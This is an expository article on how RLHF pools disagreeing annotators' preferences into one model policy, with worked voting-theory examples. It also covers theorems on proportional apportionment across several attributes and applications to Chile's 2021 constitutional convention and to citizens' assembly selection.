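# Aggregating Conflicting Feedback from Many Overlapping Groups into One Model Policy

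## How a model is tuned on feedback from people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text from the internet does not reliably follow instructions, so developers show people several of its answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, as with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

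The people who judge a model's answers disagree, partly along lines of age, region, religion or political opinion, and each person belongs to several such groups. A group that makes up a fifth of the population might reasonably ask for a fifth of the influence over how the model answers. Every other group, including those that share members with it, might also ask for influence in proportion to its size. Whether one model can satisfy all these claims together is partly a mathematical question about voting and partly an empirical question about training. Both questions start from how training turns many judgments into one pattern of behaviour.

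### From comparisons to a policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better, so a ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Comparisons are more practical than marks out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

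The comparisons train a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a single score. Write r(y) for the score of response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers y to another response z:

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the formula to learn rewards from people's choices between short video clips. It compares the formula with chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts who will win.

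Training looks for the scores that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

The loss for each comparison is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred response far above the other, and it grows steadily as the preferred response's relative score falls. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

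The last step changes the language model itself. Its policy is the rule by which it answers, written as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Call the starting policy π₀ and the tuned one π. Training looks for the π that maximises

(average score of responses drawn from π) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. The developer chooses β, and a larger β allows the policy to move further. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves some variety, keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score sensibly, and helps the text stay coherent. For an idealised policy that can assign any probabilities to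 responses, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r(y)).

Developers still use this method, though the people whose judgments shape the scores can be only indirectly involved in training the model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model that another team had already released. At this stage of training, it uses only the prompts from a public preference dataset, not the human labels. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers still help through "preference selection", while post-training as a whole aims at the values in a written constitution. Written principles do not remove the disagreement, because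 somebody has to decide which ones to include. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat a constitution as itself the product of aggregating preferences.

### Where the disagreement goes

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to one prompt, and 52 prefer y while 48 prefer z. The loss is smallest when the formula reproduces the vote, which puts the gap between the scores at log(52/48), or about 0.08. A vote of 90 to 10 would have produced a gap of 2.2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) observes that disagreement appears at this stage as a narrow margin. But the margin doesn't show why people disagreed. A hundred people who barely care and choose almost at random can produce the same 0.08 as two camps with firm and opposite views. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, attributes this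 to the standard model's assumption that one preference mechanism applies to every annotator. The fitted scores also don't show whether the 48 were mostly old or mostly northern.

The policy step then widens the margin. If the starting model gives both responses equal probability, the tuned policy gives y odds of (52/48) to the power β. With β at 1, these odds match the population's, and y appears 52% of the time. With β at 10 it appears 69% of the time, and with β at 50, 98%. Halpern and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the general tendency of strong optimisation to concentrate probability on a few high-scoring responses and amplify the majority's view.

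Some pipelines discard minority judgments before training begins. When several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's verdict, so a 52 to 48 vote looks the same in the data as a unanimous one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which such majority labels under-represented some social groups. This issue seldom arose for InstructGPT because each comparison was usually labelled by just one contractor, to save money. With one label per comparison, the reward model can detect disagreement only indirectly, from similar prompts labelled by other people.

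Part of the problem arises before any labels are combined. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that a rule for combining labels cannot by itself fix a poor choice of annotators or faulty instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that they followed instructions the researchers had written.

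How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure was 72%, where random labelling would give 50%. Much of the disagreement about summaries looks like ordinary error. The researchers on that project agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison. Taking the most common label from three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Averaging is a sensible way to handle disagreement caused by error.

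Some evidence also suggests that the InstructGPT contractors did not fall into sharply different camps. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. But the contractors were all hired through the same two channels and mostly judged everyday writing tasks, so the result is weak evidence about disagreements over religion or politics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express no underlying preference. The loss treats labels given out of carelessness, indifference or conviction the same way, and a pooled label does not record which of these produced it.

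### A hundred people and four responses

Where the disagreement is real, fitting one set of scores is a kind of election, and terms from voting theory are useful even though the match is loose. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates and elect a winner. Annotators see only a few samples from unlimited possible responses, may not resemble the wider population, and supply data for a function that must also score responses nobody has judged. A small example with a fixed list and complete rankings removes those complications, so any remaining difficulty comes from the disagreement itself.

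Imagine 100 people and four possible responses to one prompt, a, b, c and d.

| People | Number | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Young northerners | 12 | a, b, c, d |
| Young southerners | 40 | b, a, d, c |
| Old northerners | 36 | c, d, a, b |
| Old southerners | 12 | d, c, b, a |

The profile is the list of how many people hold each ranking. An attribute group is a set of people who share a recorded characteristic. This population has four: 52 young people, 48 old people, 48 northerners and 52 southerners. These groups overlap, since a young northerner belongs to two of them. A cell is a set of people who share one full combination of attributes, such as the 12 young northerners. A preference group is a set of people who want the same responses, whatever their characteristics. For simplicity, every cell in the example is also a preference group. But Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in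 *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for representing disagreement, that people with similar backgrounds still differ in meaningful ways.

Three voting terms recur in research on reward models. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to another randomly drawn response. Response d, for instance, has the support of 52 people against c and of 48 against each of a and b, so its Borda score is 49.3%. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Here the Condorcet winner is b, which wins each vote by 52 to 48 and is also the response that standard training favours. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If three people rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, which is called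 a Condorcet cycle. Random dictatorship is the rule that draws one person at random, with an equal chance for everybody, and gives that person's favourite response.

In the example, random dictatorship chooses a with probability 12%, b with 40%, c with 36% and d with 12%. This is a lottery, meaning a fixed probability distribution over the responses to a prompt that is the same for every user. Another lottery puts 52% on b and 48% on c. We can compare the two by each group's influence, which is the total probability a lottery puts on the favourite responses of the group's members. For example, the favourites of the young are a and b, and those of the northerners are a and c.

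| Group | Share of population | Influence under 52% b, 48% c | Influence under 12% a, 40% b, 36% c, 12% d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Old | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| North | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| South | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Young northerners | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| Young southerners | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| Old northerners | 36% | 48% | 36% |
| Old southerners | 12% | 0% | 12% |

Both lotteries satisfy marginal proportionality, meaning that each single-attribute group gets influence matching its share of the population. An auditor who checked the results by age and then by region would therefore find nothing wrong with the lottery on b and c, even though it never gives 24 of the 100 people their favourite response. Only the four-response lottery satisfies intersectional proportionality, which requires each cell's influence to match its share of the population.

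The gap between the two standards can be wider than this. Shifting equal amounts of probability from b and c, split equally between a and d, leaves the totals for young, old, north and south unchanged. If this continues as far as possible, a and d have 48% each, b has 4% and c has nothing. Age and region are still perfectly balanced, but b and c, the favourites of 76 people, have only 4% of the probability between them.

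Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar failure at the level of the whole population. In their hypothetical case, people in one half of a population choose an answer 80% of the time and those in the other half choose it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50%. They also warn that the usual formula for computing a population average from group averages requires groups that do not overlap. The four attribute groups in the example overlap and add up to 200% of the population, while the four cells add up to 100%.

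One drawback of cells is that they get small quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 cells, and many would contain few annotators or none. The form of the data can also be an obstacle, since in this example pooled pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine how large the cells are.

Counting favourites is also a choice, and the two lotteries tie in every cell when compared by average rank. Under the lottery on b and c, a young northerner gets their second choice 52% of the time and their third choice 48% of the time. The four-response lottery adds a 12% chance of their favourite and a 12% chance of the response they like least, but the average rank is 2.48 in both cases. The argument for intersectional proportionality must therefore rest on something else, perhaps that each cell is entitled to have its own view expressed, or that people care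 more about sometimes getting their first choice than about avoiding their last.

### What is supposed to be proportional

A promise to give groups proportional influence could apply to the annotators, the scores or the replies, and keeping it for one does not guarantee keeping it for the others.

A developer can recruit annotators in the proportions 12, 40, 36 and 12. This matters because the developer can only aggregate opinions it has collected. But if all the annotators' comparisons go into one reward model, the tuned model's answers may not match those proportions. Under strong optimisation, the tuned model can give the same response nearly every time, even if the panel was perfectly representative.

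A developer can also adjust how much each group's comparisons count towards the scores. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group, which would be a deliberate departure from proportionality. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds that any single reward already contains some implicit weighting, whether or not the developer chose it. But a group's weight in the scores may not match its influence on the policy's responses. Even if a reward model predicted exactly how people would vote on every pair of responses, a policy trained on it could still give only one response from each pair.

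The influence figures in the table concern the policy and come closest to what Wu and Bodhwani call distributional pluralism, where a model reproduces how often each response occurs in a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this from steerable pluralism, where a model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies, and from Overton pluralism, where it covers the range of views people hold.

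Even a policy with the right proportions gives each user one reply at a time, so the proportions appear only over many replies. If 100 people ask the same question and the four-response lottery picks each reply, about 40 will receive b, but they will generally not be the 40 who wanted it. A young southerner gets b with probability 40% and c, their last choice, with probability 36%. Halpern and colleagues see value in this kind of sampling for repeated use, especially creative work, because it preserves variety. Someone who asks once about an important decision has much less to gain from it.

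If an operator always serves the model's most probable response, both lotteries produce b every time, whatever proportions the training achieved. A single reply can also set out several views side by side. In the example, that would be a fifth response, and the four rankings don't show whether people would place it above or below their own favourite.

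## Theorems on dividing seats by several characteristics at once

The mathematics of proportional shares is most developed for parliaments, where groups compete for seats. Seats can't be divided, so exact shares must be rounded to whole numbers. A proportional rounding always exists when the seats must match one characteristic, such as party, and nearly always exists when they must match two, such as party and region. With three, it may not exist. Probabilities don't have to be whole numbers, so these theorems affect a lottery over responses differently from a single reply.

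### One characteristic

Suppose three parties win 129, 102 and 69 votes and share ten seats. Their exact shares are 4.3, 3.4 and 2.3 seats. Rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 4, 3 and 2, which leaves one seat empty.

A divisor method solves this by multiplying every party's votes by the same number, rounding the results, and adjusting the multiplier until the seats add up to ten. Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo (2022), in *Multidimensional political apportionment*, use these figures to compare the two most common versions. The Jefferson or D'Hondt method rounds down. A multiplier of 0.039 turns the votes into 5.03, 3.98 and 2.69, so the parties get 5, 3 and 2 seats. The Webster or Sainte-Laguë method rounds to the nearest whole number. A multiplier of 0.0347 gives 4.48, 3.54 and 2.39, so the parties get 4, 4 and 2 seats. A suitable multiplier always exists if a number exactly on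 the rounding threshold can be rounded up or down.

The method of largest remainders, or Hamilton's method, works from the exact shares instead. It first gives each party the whole-number part of its share, here 4, 3 and 2. It then gives the remaining seat to the party with the largest leftover fraction, here the second party with 0.4.

### Two characteristics

In 1989 Michel Balinski and Gabrielle Demange extended divisor methods to dividing seats by two characteristics at once. The votes form a table with a row for each party and a column for each district, and the rules fix the number of seats for every row and column. Their biproportional method uses one multiplier per row and one per column. The number of seats in each entry is its votes times its row and column multipliers, rounded.

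Cembrano and colleagues illustrate the method by splitting the same 300 votes between two districts with five seats each, and rounding down.

| Party | Votes in district 1 | Votes in district 2 | Party multiplier | Seats in district 1 | Seats in district 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 45 | 0.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 69 | 33 | 0.06 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 42 | 27 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| District multiplier | 0.5 | 1 | | | |

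The first party's entry in district 1, for example, is 84 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 2.94, which rounds down to 2. The parties still get 5, 3 and 2 seats overall, and each district still gets five. District 1 cast 195 votes and district 2 only 105, so the district multipliers make a vote in district 2 count twice as much as a vote in district 1.

If every entry contains some votes, there are multipliers that meet all the totals, and the resulting allocation is unique apart from ties. Several Swiss cantons elect their parliaments this way.

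The method always works because a table of fractions with whole-number row and column totals can always be rounded to whole numbers without changing those totals. Suppose ten seats must be split equally between young and old, and also equally between northerners and southerners. A fractional solution gives 1.2 seats to young northerners, 3.8 to young southerners, 3.8 to old northerners and 1.2 to old southerners. Moving 0.2 of a seat from young northerners to young southerners keeps the young at five, but leaves the north 0.2 short and the south with 0.2 too many. Moving 0.2 from old southerners to old northerners corrects both, and the four groups then have 1, 4, 4 and 1 seats.

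Larger tables work the same way. A row or column with a whole-number total can't contain exactly one fraction, so from any fraction one can move to another in the same row, then to another in that column, and so on until the path closes into a loop. Adding a small amount to every second entry of the loop and subtracting it from the others leaves all the totals unchanged. The amount can grow until at least one entry becomes whole, and repeating the procedure removes all the fractions. Mathematicians call the underlying property total unimodularity.

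The rounded table also has to stay proportional to the votes. *Multidimensional Apportionment through Discrepancy Theory*, a fuller 2021 version of Cembrano, Correa and Verdugo's work, writes the problem as a linear program, an optimisation problem that allows fractional seats. In its best solution, an entry is fractional only if its scaled votes fall exactly on the threshold between rounding up and rounding down, so both neighbouring whole numbers are correct roundings.

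### Three characteristics

Now suppose that a committee has two seats and needs one young and one old member, one northerner and one southerner, and one woman and one man. The pool contains four people:

- a young northern woman
- an old southern woman
- a young southern man
- an old northern man

Any two of the four candidates share exactly one characteristic, so every pair breaks one quota. For instance, choosing the two women leaves out men, and choosing the two northerners leaves out the south. But giving each candidate half a seat would satisfy all three quotas, because exactly two of the four have each characteristic.

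The loop argument fails here because each candidate now counts towards three totals. Raising the young northern woman above one half means lowering both the young southern man, the only other young candidate, and the old northern man, the only other northerner. These are the only two men, so the committee would have too few men. The four halves therefore cannot be changed without missing at least one total.

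Adding more types of candidate lets the committee meet its quotas, but not necessarily in proportion to votes. If all eight combinations are available, a young northern woman and an old southern man make a balanced pair. But suppose each of the four original types won 100 votes and each of the other four won one vote. Every balanced pair then combines a 100-vote type with its exact opposite, a one-vote type. Seating the old southern man requires large multipliers for the old, for southerners or for men. Each of the other three 100-vote types shares two of those characteristics with him, so the same multipliers raise their scaled votes too. With rounding down, he and the young northern woman each need scaled votes of at least 1 to win a seat. Multiplying together the formulas for the other three 100-vote types then gives a product of at least 10,000, so at least one of them has scaled votes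 above 21. That type would be due at least 21 seats when it is supposed to get none. The other three balanced pairs fail for the same reason.

Cembrano and colleagues prove that failures occur even in a table this small with votes in every entry, whatever fixed fraction a divisor method uses as its rounding threshold. They also prove that deciding whether a proportional allocation exists is NP-complete for three or more characteristics, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof shows that a fast method would also solve three-dimensional matching, a known hard problem. That problem is to decide whether some selection from a list of permitted triples, such as one teacher, one room and one hour, uses every teacher, room and hour exactly once.

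This difficulty arises only when the characteristics have many possible values. If each has a fixed number of values, the time a computer needs to settle the question grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Computation is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer who wants to balance three age bands, four regions and two genders. An exact solution may still not exist, as the example with two values of each characteristic shows.

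### Allowing small errors

Allowing groups to miss their quotas by a few seats removes most of the difficulty. Let u₁ be the largest error allowed for any group defined by the first characteristic, u₂ the same for the second, and so on up to u_d for d characteristics. Cembrano and colleagues prove that a proportional allocation within these limits exists whenever

1/(u₁ + 2) + 1/(u₂ + 2) + … + 1/(u_d + 2) ≤ 1

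and a fractional solution exists, which is always true if every entry has votes. With two characteristics the errors can both be zero, which recovers the result of Balinski and Demange. With three, it is enough to allow one seat of error for every group. One characteristic can also be exact if the other two allow errors of 2 and 2, or of 1 and 4. With d characteristics, an error of d − 2 seats per group is always enough.

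The proof includes an algorithm that rounds the fractional solution gradually. At each step, it enforces the totals of groups that still have at least u + 2 fractional entries, where u is the error allowed for that group, and stops enforcing the others. Each fractional entry belongs to one group per characteristic, so the inequality above ensures that there are never more enforced totals than fractional entries. This leaves enough freedom to make another entry whole. When the algorithm stops enforcing a group's total, the group has at most u + 1 fractional entries left. Rounding them changes its total by less than u + 1 seats, so by at most u. The allocation stays proportional because, as with two characteristics, the fractional entries lie exactly on a rounding threshold.

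Cembrano and colleagues show that if seat totals must be exact for two characteristics, no fixed allowance for error on the third is large enough for every case. They leave open whether it is always possible to have no error on one characteristic and an error of at most 1 on each of the other two.

Small errors in individual groups can also add up. If each of 28 districts may be one seat over, a parliament could end up with 28 extra members. *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* (Cembrano, Moraga and Verdugo, 2025) keeps the condition on group errors and adds a limit on the error in the total number of seats. If groups in all three characteristics may be off by up to two seats, the total is off by at most two, however many groups there are. If they may be off by only one, and one characteristic has two groups with fixed quotas, such as women and men, the total is again off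 by at most two. These are worst cases, and simulations with votes from Chile's Constitutional Convention election produced much smaller errors.

An error of one seat matters more in a smaller body. In a parliament of 150, it changes a group's share by less than one percentage point. In the two-seat committee, the theorem allows both seats to go to women who together meet the age and region quotas, which leaves men with no seat.

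### Choosing from a fixed pool

Organisers of a committee often have a list of volunteers and a target for each characteristic, but no votes for each combination of characteristics. Lang and Skowron (2015) study this problem in *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation*. Each candidate has a value for every attribute, each attribute has a target distribution, and the task is to choose k candidates whose distribution is as close as possible to the targets. Their approach needs one target per attribute value, whereas earlier work on constrained approval voting set a target for every combination of values.

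"Close" can mean several things. Lang and Skowron define three loss functions, all based on the gaps between the committee's shares and the target shares:

- the sum of all the gaps
- the largest gap within each attribute, summed over attributes
- the single largest gap anywhere

The choice of loss function affects who gets a seat. In one example, a research department chooses a four-person recruiting committee from a pool of ten. Its targets are 50% women, 55% from research area A, 25% from B, 20% from C, 30% junior and 30% local. One committee has three men and one woman but is within five percentage points of every other target. Another has two men and two women, but nobody from area C and too many local members. The first has the smaller sum of gaps (0.8 against 0.9), while the second has the smaller maximum gap (0.20 against 0.25). The first two loss functions therefore favour a committee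 with one large imbalance over one with several moderate imbalances, and the third does the opposite.

With a single attribute and enough candidates of each kind, all three loss functions give the same seats as the method of largest remainders, so the model generalises that method. Lang and Skowron set D'Hondt and similar methods aside as less relevant to their model. Some properties of largest remainders still hold with several attributes, depending on the candidate pool. A pool has full supply if it contains at least k candidates for every combination of attribute values.

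| Property | One attribute | Several attributes, full supply | Several attributes, limited pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value with a higher target never gets fewer seats than one with a lower target | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Each value gets its exact share, rounded up or down | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Raising one value's target, while the others keep their proportions to each other, never costs that value seats | Holds | Holds | Holds for two-valued attributes if the loss is the sum of gaps, but can fail in general |
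| Enlarging the committee never costs any value seats | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

A limited pool of candidates can make it impossible to meet every target, even when each target is a whole number of seats. For example, if the only member of a committee should be old and northern, but the only candidates are an old southerner and a young northerner, either choice misses one target completely.

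Limited pools also make the search hard. Lang and Skowron prove that when there are many attributes, deciding whether any committee matches all the targets exactly is NP-complete, even if each attribute has only two values. They propose starting with a random committee and swapping members as long as this reduces the loss. For two-valued attributes and whole-number targets, swapping one member at a time guarantees that the sum of gaps exceeds the best possible by at most 1 per attribute. This guarantee is weak, since the sum can never exceed 2 per attribute. Swapping two at a time lowers the bound to about 0.6 per attribute for a committee of 100.

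With full supply, the search is easy because the organisers can treat each attribute separately. But if the targets ignore cells, a committee can meet them all and still be far from proportional to the cells. Take the population from the earlier example, with 12 young northerners, 40 young southerners, 36 old northerners and 12 old southerners, and choose a committee of 25. The targets are 13 young and 12 old members, and 12 northerners and 13 southerners. Lang and Skowron's construction lines up the seats, labels the first 13 young and the rest old, and then does the same for region. If the southern labels come first, the committee has 13 young southerners and 12 old northerners, which matches the earlier lottery with only b and c. If the northern labels come first, it has 12 young northerners, 1 young southerner and 12 old southerners, which matches the lottery that gives b 4% and c nothing.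 Both committees meet every target exactly, but a committee in proportion to the cells would have 3 young northerners, 10 young southerners, 9 old northerners and 3 old southerners.

### From seats to probabilities

A lottery does not require rounding, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the four candidates for the two-seat committee represent four equal parts of a population, and each part has a different favourite response. If the lottery picks each response with 25% probability, the young, the old, northerners, southerners, women and men each have 50% of the influence.

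For any number of attributes, there is a lottery that meets every group's claim. Random dictatorship is one such lottery, because the probability that the chosen person belongs to a group equals the group's share of the population, however many attributes define the group. Each group's influence is therefore at least its population share, and can be larger if people outside the group have the same favourites.

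Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*, show that scaling by multipliers without rounding gives exactly one fractional solution for any number of characteristics. They also prove that this scaling is the only method satisfying three axioms, including consistency, which requires the method to give the same answer when applied to part of the table with that part's totals.

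A developer could use such scaling to correct a panel of annotators that doesn't match the population. If recruiters reached twice as many young people as they should have, the panel might have 24 young northerners, 80 young southerners, 36 old northerners and 12 old southerners. Halving the weight of the young would restore the correct proportions of 12, 40, 36 and 12. Scaling works less well when the shortage is in one cell. If recruiters found only 6 young northerners but the right number of everyone else, scaling to the correct totals for age and region would give young northerners and old southerners about 9% of the weight each, although each group makes up 12% of the population. The result would satisfy marginal proportionality but not intersectional proportionality.

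A lottery is proportional only on average. Drawing one of the six possible pairs at random for the two-seat committee gives each candidate a seat half the time and meets each quota on average, but every pair breaks a quota. Similarly, if a response has a 52% probability, the number of times it appears in 100 replies has a standard deviation of 5. Planning the 100 replies in advance could reduce this variation. The replies would then be like seats, and with three attributes the rounding theorem would allow errors of one reply per group.

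A single reply corresponds to a parliament with one seat. If the young and the old have different favourites, a reply can't be 52% one and 48% the other, so an error of one seat is an error in the whole allocation. Always serving the most probable response rounds the lottery over responses to a single option for every user.

The comparison with seats is limited because candidates have an age and a region, and responses don't. A response represents young people only in the sense that they want it, so theorems about groups with shared preferences may fit a model better than theorems about recorded attributes. Unlike a candidate, who can't be both young and old, one response can also represent both young northerners and old southerners if it is the favourite of both groups.

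## Records from elections, citizens' assemblies and reserved posts

Public bodies have applied quotas to overlapping groups for years. Chile balanced an elected convention by party, district and gender. Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose volunteers to fit several quotas at once, and Indian public employers reserve posts for groups that share members. Records from these cases show how large rounding errors are in practice and what happens to people who belong to several groups.

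### Party, district and gender in Chile

In May 2021 Chileans elected a convention of 155 members to write a new constitution. Seventeen seats went to ethnic minority groups through a parallel election. The other 138 came from 28 districts with three to eight seats each, where each voter could choose one candidate. The numbers of women and men elected in each district had to be equal, or differ by one if the district had an odd number of seats.

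As Cembrano and colleagues describe it, the election authority handled each district separately:

1. It divided the district's seats among the lists by the D'Hondt method, and then divided each list's seats among its sublists in the same way.
2. It provisionally seated the candidates with the most votes in each sublist.
3. If one gender had too many seats, it removed that gender's least popular winner and seated the most popular unelected candidate of the other gender from the same sublist. It repeated this until the district was balanced.

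Each swap stayed within a sublist, so the gender rule never moved a seat from one party to another. The mismatch between national votes and seats came from dividing the seats in 28 small districts. D'Hondt rounds down, which favours large lists, and the rounding errors added up across districts. The sixth most popular list, XA, won almost 4% of the vote and no seats.

Cembrano and colleagues recomputed the result using multipliers for party, district and gender together. In their basic method, the national vote determines each list's total, the law determines each district's total, and each gender gets half the seats. One variant excludes lists with less than 3% of the vote, another guarantees a seat to the most popular candidate in each district, and a third does both. The vote shares below leave out lists too small to win a seat under any method.

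| List | Votes | Actual rule | Basic three-way method | With 3% threshold | With district winners | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP (right) | 22.8% | 37 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| YQ (left) | 20.7% | 28 | 30 | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| LP (independents) | 18.3% | 27 | 27 | 28 | 26 | 27 |
| YB (centre-left) | 16.0% | 25 | 23 | 25 | 23 | 24 |
| INN (independents) | 8.7% | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
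| XA | 3.8% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All others | 9.7% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

Rounding caused few deviations from the required totals. The basic method and the variant with district winners met every total exactly, and the two variants with a threshold missed the gender totals by one seat. The theorem guarantees a solution only if the gender totals can be off by four seats and the district totals by one. In simulations with 1,200 sets of random votes, most elections needed no deviation. The rest usually needed a deviation of one seat in the gender totals, and very rarely two or three.

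The choice of which totals to match had larger effects. Under the basic three-way method, one measure of error, the distance between the lists' seat shares and vote shares, falls from 4.6% to 1.8% nationally but rises from 14.5% to 18.5% in the average district. Some local favourites also lose their seats. An independent who came first in district 9 won a seat under the actual rule and would have lost it under the basic method, but would have kept it under the variants that protect district winners.

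The three-way methods also balance gender only across the whole convention. Cembrano and colleagues give a 33-seat example adapted from the votes in three districts. The basic method meets every total, but one district gets four women and two men, another gets six women and nine men, and the third gets seven women and five men. Chile's actual rule directly controlled how many women and men each district elected.

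All these comparisons reuse ballots that people cast under the old rule. Parties might have formed different alliances and voters might have chosen differently if they had known that small lists could win seats nationally.

### Volunteers for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. The selection process is called sortition. Typically only 2% to 5% of people accept an invitation, according to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020). Organisers therefore invite many people at random and choose a panel from the volunteers, using quotas for features such as age, gender and education.

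The organisers of Climate Assembly UK in 2020 invited 30,000 households, with about 60,000 eligible residents, and 1,715 people (2.9%) volunteered for the 110 seats. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white residents were more likely to volunteer. Only four volunteers were not at all concerned about climate change, so no selection rule could have given that group the 6.5 seats proportional to its share of the population.

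Quotas on single features correct only part of the imbalance, because quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee any seats for young women. Flanigan and colleagues tested the selection method that the assembly's organisers used at the time, which picked volunteers one by one to fill the quotas. In a simulated population of 60 million, some people's overall chance of getting a seat was less than half the average, while others' was 1.3 times the average. The method gave too few seats to people who belonged to several groups that rarely volunteer.

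A quota for every cell would solve this, but the cells can outnumber the seats, as Ebadian and Micha (2024) point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*. The Climate Assembly analysis used six features with 25 values in total, which make at least 480 cells no matter how the values are divided among the features. The average cell would therefore be due less than a quarter of a seat. Organisers also often don't know what share of the population such narrow groups make up.

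Flanigan and colleagues instead give each volunteer a chance of selection inversely proportional to their estimated probability of volunteering. Someone from a group in which 1% volunteer gets five times the chance of someone from a group in which 5% do. Organisers don't know the characteristics of people who ignored the invitation, so the researchers estimated these probabilities by comparing the volunteers with a general population survey. They assumed that each characteristic multiplies the probability of volunteering by its own factor.

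On the Climate Assembly pool, this gave every group defined by a single feature an expected number of seats within one seat of its proportional share, and no panel missed a share by more than five seats. Everyone in the simulated population had nearly the same overall chance of a seat, so every cell got close to its proportional share on average, however many features defined it. But the simulation assumed that the estimated probabilities of volunteering were correct. If young northerners volunteer less often than estimated from their age and region separately, their weights will be too low.

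### What random selection guarantees

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. In principle, organisers could do this by drawing panels at random from the pool until one fits, but that would take far too long. The algorithm instead counts the ways to complete a valid panel. It considers the volunteers one at a time and includes each with a probability equal to the share of possible completions that contain them. When there are too many quotas to count in this way, it handles as many as it can and discards panels that break the others. It produced panels for 78 of 86 real pools.

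The earlier example of a committee of 25, chosen from 100 people with quotas for age and region, shows how this can protect cells. The quotas allow anything from 0 to 12 young northerners, but most of the possible panels have close to three, the proportional number. If all 100 people volunteer, a random choice among the valid panels includes two, three or four young northerners in 90% of draws, and none in about one draw in 600.

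The protection weakens if the pool is skewed. Suppose only three young northerners volunteer, while everyone in the other groups does. The average panel then has 1.5 young northerners, and 6% of panels have none. Old southerners also fall to an average of 1.5 seats, although they all volunteered, because these quotas require as many old southerners as young northerners.

de Azevedo and Gölz compared several methods on 39 real pools. Leximin makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, and Goldilocks limits both very low and very high chances. Both usually draw from a short list of panels. Legacy is an older method that fills quotas step by step. The researchers also tested a version that keeps Leximin's individual chances but otherwise makes the choice of panel as random as possible.

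| Method | Distinct combinations of features on a panel (normalised, higher is more diverse) | Correlation among features (normalised, lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.823 | 0.655 |
| Goldilocks | 0.830 | 0.651 |
| Legacy | 0.908 | 0.602 |
| Leximin's chances, maximally random | 0.910 | 0.601 |
| All valid panels equally likely | 0.914 | 0.599 |

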